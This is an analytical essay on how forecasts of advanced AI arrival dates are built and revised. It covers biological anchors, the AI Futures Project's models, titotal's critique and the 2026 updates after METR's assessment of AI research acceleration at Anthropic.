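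All these problems are worse when few leading models exist at the forecast origin. Epoch's current data contain five record-setting models released by 1 September 2024, starting with GPT-4. A straight line fitted to them rises by 2.3 points a year and reaches 150 points in late 2033, but GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025. Adding one weaker model, Meta's LLaMA-65B from February 2023, raises the slope to 9.3 points a year and moves the forecast to August 2026. This reduces the error in the predicted score for August 2025 from 19 points to 10, and the error in the date from eight years to one.

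## Causal models rerun with new evidence: biological anchors and the AI Futures Model

Unlike a trend fit, which extends past results without explaining them, a causal model estimates when the drivers of progress, such as computing power, better algorithms and the help that AI gives to its own developers, will be enough to reach a milestone. When the estimated date moves, an analyst can check whether the cause was new data, a changed parameter (a number the forecaster supplies), a changed structure or a changed target. New data reflect events since the earlier forecast origin, but the forecaster could often have made the other three changes back then.

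### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, circulated her report on biological anchors in 2020. Its milestone was transformative AI, meaning roughly AI with an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020. The lowest of Cotra's anchors was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Between them were estimates based on the human genome and on neural networks of roughly the brain's size.
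2. Give each anchor a weight, which produces a probability distribution over the computation needed.
3. Lower the requirement each year as algorithms improve.
4. Project how much computation a developer could afford, from its price and from how much developers will spend on one training run.
5. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that a developer could by then afford.

If R is the computation needed with 2020 algorithms, A(t) the gain in algorithmic efficiency since then, S(t) the spending on one training run and H(t) the number of operations a dollar buys, the milestone becomes affordable when

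R / A(t) ≤ S(t) × H(t).

If the requirement is ten billion times what a developer could afford in 2020, the gap is 33 doublings. Under assumptions close to Cotra's, spending doubles every two years, operations per dollar double every two and a half, and algorithmic efficiency grows by 30% a year. Together these close about 1.3 doublings a year, so the milestone becomes affordable after 26 years, in 2046. At that rate, each factor of ten in the requirement adds 2.6 years, and the 17 factors of ten between the lowest and highest anchors span 44 years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the weights given to the anchors, which no data from 2020 could settle.

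The report's median was about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. She changed the target by lowering the bar for transformative AI, changed a parameter by giving more weight to ways of training it that need less compute, and changed the model's structure by allowing for AI speeding up its own development. She also cited new data showing surprisingly fast progress since 2020. The lower bar would have brought the date forward even if AI had made no progress in those two years. Her probability of transformative AI by 2050 rose from about 50% to about 60%, a much smaller change than the ten-year revision suggests.

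Adding a feedback loop can move the date just as far by itself. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The essay says even 2043 now feels late, although AI had barely begun to improve itself, so the missing loop can't be the main reason the original forecast was too late.

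Checking the inputs one at a time gave a better explanation. John Crox did this for Davidson's model in 2025, using Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. According to the essay, as quoted in a reader's comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation but put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, which measured progress on matching AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system.

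Five years of growth at 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while five years at 200% a year multiplies it by 243. Although the other two growth rates were good forecasts, correcting this one in the simplified example above cuts the wait from 26 years to 13 and moves the date from 2046 to 2033.

### The April 2025 model and titotal's critique

The AI Futures Project published its first timelines model alongside *AI 2027*. The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the leading company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. One version extrapolated METR's time horizon to the task length a superhuman coder would need to handle. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, then added time for each remaining gap between that benchmark and real work. Both versions assumed that AI would speed up research along the way.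 Their median forecasts were 2027 and 2028.

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique arguing that the model lacked both a strong conceptual basis and "empirical validation with existing data" (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*). When run backwards, the model fitted past time horizons badly, while many other curves fitted them well and gave very different dates. titotal also saw no good reason for the 45% weight on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

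The shape of the curve also changes how much the other parameters affect the forecast. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and the time horizon required for a superhuman coder is ten doublings away. Tripling that requirement delays the forecast date by about eight months if the doubling time stays constant. The delay is only a month and a half if each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, as on a graph the authors had published.

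The project stood by superexponential growth and later said it should have given it more than 45% weight. But it found a bug in how the code calculated the research speed-up, and fixing it made the median nine months later. Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 in the time-horizon version with Eli Lifland's parameters. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

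None of that 27-month revision came from news about AI. The corrected model also fitted the past much better under superexponential growth, but the authors called this luck because they had not run the model backwards before publishing. A rolling-origin test would probably have exposed the bug.

In April 2025, Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than the median from either version of the model, because he thought the model might be wrong or missing something.

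### The AI Futures Model

The replacement, released at the end of December 2025, tracks effective compute (training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) through three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, which lets researchers run more experiments. In the second, it takes over research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. In the third, automated research feeds back into still better AI. Each author supplies a distribution for every parameter, and the model draws from these to simulate thousands of possible futures.

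The first stage's milestone is Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers. The original version estimated when this milestone would arrive from the time horizon such an AI would need and the effective compute required to reach it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full coding automation three to five years later than the April model did, largely because it assumes less help from AI before that point. The delay would be a little longer if both models forecast the same milestone, because the new model's Automated Coder is slightly easier to achieve than the April model's superhuman coder.

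Lifland's own forecast changed less than his model's did, because he had already discounted the old model. It went from 2030 for the superhuman coder to early 2032 for Automated Coder. He also adjusted the new model's output. In January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, his median for Automated Coder was a year and a half later than the model's. An analyst could rerun the model at past dates, but not Lifland's adjustment to its output.

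| Origin | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 to April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 to October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 to January 2050) |

The dates are medians for Automated Coder. The August brackets show the 10th to 90th percentile range and come from Lifland and colleagues. All three authors used the same model. Their 10th percentiles are within five months of one another, but their 90th percentiles are spread over forty years, so they disagree mainly about what happens if the current pace does not last.

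Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved about two years earlier in seven months. The changes behind each update were of different kinds.

| Update | New data | Parameters | Structure | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Time horizons of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Faster doubling; shorter required time horizon (Kokotajlo) | No major change | Same milestone, but METR had changed its tasks |
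| August 2026 | Staff surveys, company revenue, a test of research taste | Faster gains in research taste (Lifland) | Two new ways to date Automated Coder; simulated training runs | Now assumes nobody slows AI down |
| November 2026 | METR's study of Anthropic | Only simulations that match the study | Several simple extrapolations added | Main milestone becomes an automated researcher |

### April 2026: a faster trend and a lower bar

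According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% time horizon required for Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A plain exponential gives a rough estimate of how much each change contributed. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about one hour. Three working years is about 6,000 hours, which is 12.6 doublings away, or 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling. Cutting the doubling time to 4 months reduces this to 50 months, and then cutting the requirement to one year reduces it to 44. The faster doubling therefore accounts for 19 of the 25 months saved, and the lower requirement for six. Making the changes in the opposite order gives 16 months for the faster doubling and nine for the lower requirement. The median moved by only about a year and a half because time horizons already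 accelerate in the full model, which makes the later doublings short.

METR's new tasks account for some of the change in doubling time, even though that change looks like the data-driven part of the revision. By Costa's estimate, one old doubling equals about 1.2 new ones, and dividing 5.5 months by 1.2 gives about 4.6, close to Lifland's new figure of 4.5. A stretched scale should also have lengthened the required time horizon, leaving the forecast date unchanged, but Kokotajlo shortened the required horizon instead.

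Claude Code's revenue also pointed to fast progress, so moving the date earlier was reasonable. But the size of the revision depended on a judgment about how impressive one model was and on a change in METR's measurement method.

### August 2026: three ways to date Automated Coder

By August the authors had lost some confidence in time horizons. Nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, so 1 means no help at all. In the simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially:

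wait = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1)).

Here U is today's uplift, U* the uplift at Automated Coder and d the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now and 20 at Automated Coder, with a doubling time of five months. That leaves 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The formula also shows how much the date depends on each guess.

| Assumption | Date of Automated Coder |
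|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 4, as in Anthropic's April survey | September 2027 |
| Uplift now is 1.2, the top of METR's measured range | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |

Uncertainty about how much AI currently helps programmers moves the forecast date by 20 months. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 but thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that sometimes denied them its use. Anthropic's staff reported a geometric mean uplift of 4, but people probably overestimate how much a tool helps them.

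The growth rate is no more certain. It is based on a rise in reported uplift from 1.25 to 4 within seven months. The AI Futures Project notes that the lower figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, while the higher one is a geometric mean from a later survey. Taken literally, the rise implies a doubling time of two months. The project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later model, Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

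The revenue method estimates how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, assuming that the leading company's annualised revenue continues to rise tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index was rising by about 15 points a year, which implies about tenfold revenue growth a year. The forecasters instead used the current revenue growth of five to seven times a year, because they expected growth to slow.

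Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three methods use the same model and the same projected growth in effective compute, and one person guessed the parameters for all three. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters but may have been biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his uplift parameters.

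Kokotajlo's final median was one month earlier than the model's. Lifland's forecast was later than the model's, to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, forecasting for the first time, thought the model was overconfident and gave a 60% probability of Automated Coder by January 2030, compared with the model's 70%.

### November 2026: an outcome the model had thought unlikely

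The first serious test came within three months, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues combined METR's twofold acceleration with its guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, which gave a 1.7-fold speed-up (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Kokotajlo's August distribution had given this speed-up less than a 4% chance.

An outcome in the forecast's 4% tail is a bad miss, but the outcome is itself an estimate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution is a factor of only 1.3. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted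 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A hypothetical example shows how much this noise matters. Suppose the August model had a median speed-up of 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and METR's range is a 90% interval. The chance that METR would report at least 1.7 is then about 12%, three times the chance that the true speed-up is that large. A forecaster who combined the model with METR's report would estimate a speed-up of about 1.4.

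The forecasters instead kept the August parameter distributions, ran the simulations and discarded those that did not match METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulations would reach 1.7 by November. The dates in the remaining runs form the new forecast. This is ordinary conditioning on evidence, and it is sound if the model's structure is right. But the remaining runs are extreme cases within the model, and an outcome that extreme is also a reason to doubt the structure.

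The milestone was now the superhuman AI researcher, reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI.

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered to a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
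| Growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The filtered median is February, three months after the forecast origin. It moves later if the simulations must also show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because most runs that fit November alone had a larger speed-up by then. Rather than adopting the February median, the model's developers each concluded that the milestone would probably arrive at some point in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz puts the chance of arrival in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

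They tried changing the model's parameters and structure but reached no strong conclusion about what caused the August error. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AI that is close to Automated Coder but not there yet. This fits their finding that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must recently have added more uplift than earlier points did. An error of that kind would lie in the link between ability and usefulness, which the August update had just made its preferred method of forecasting.

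Tadepalli suggests that the model may not have been so wrong. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. If experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model implies that progress would be 1.24 times faster with no extra help from AI. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 31% of a twofold acceleration, which leaves AI as the larger cause, but 64% of a 1.4-fold acceleration. Tadepalli expects experimental compute to have mattered about as much as AI, which is easier to believe if METR's central estimate is too high.

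He also doubts the self-reports. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their uplift as high as a factor of 12 by October. By his calculation, even a factor of seven would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and their median answers (30% of computing power or 40% of staff) imply an uplift of only 1.3 and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. But the question compared OpenAI's latest AI with GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, and 1.1 underestimates AI's whole effect.

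Cotra (2026) read METR's report much as the AI Futures Project did. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she judged that Anthropic had crossed the threshold its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, whereas her model six years earlier had put transformative AI three decades away.

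### Grading *AI 2027* at three dates

The project also forecasts by comparing the pace of real events with that of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August 2026, Kokotajlo reasoned that Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if events moved at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if they moved at 60%. The forecast therefore depends partly on the estimated pace, which has changed with the date and method of the estimate.

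| Grade published | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Forecasts for 2025, averaged by category | About 65% of the scenario's pace |
| February 2026 | The same forecasts, averaged individually | 75% (mean) or 84% (median) |
| August 2026 | Later forecasts, with some old ones dropped | 70–90% |
| November 2026 | Speed-up of progress due to AI | Five months ahead |

Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the average by category in February, but the other choice would have raised the grade by more than the next six months of data did. Changes in method also accounted for part of the rise in August. They removed old forecasts, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025, when SWE-bench Verified had reached 74.5% instead of the predicted 85%. They also began grading the effects of public and internal AI on research separately.

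On the same data, METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. The original scenario also looks much less accurate when compared with work inside companies. Naam finds that it implies time horizons at 80% success that are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal data show, and 114 times as long as Google's.

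The 65% figure also combines metrics that differ widely. Second Thoughts, a blog on AI progress, pointed out that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted, and that the 65% mostly reflected metrics such as benchmark scores and data centres. A commenter who appears to be one of the scenario's authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Uplift is closer to what drives the scenario, in which automated research causes the later breakthroughs. It is also the hardest metric to grade, because the authors have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

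A pace below 100% was likely from the start. Astral Codex Ten had suggested reading *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

The November result, "five months ahead," is based on how much AI is speeding up progress, which did not reach the same level in the scenario until about spring 2027. The earlier grades compare how far AI and its industry had come with their progress in the scenario. AI could therefore be less capable than in the scenario but improving faster. The closest earlier metric is uplift, which had the lowest grade in February. Either AI's contribution to research grew extraordinarily quickly in nine months, or at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.
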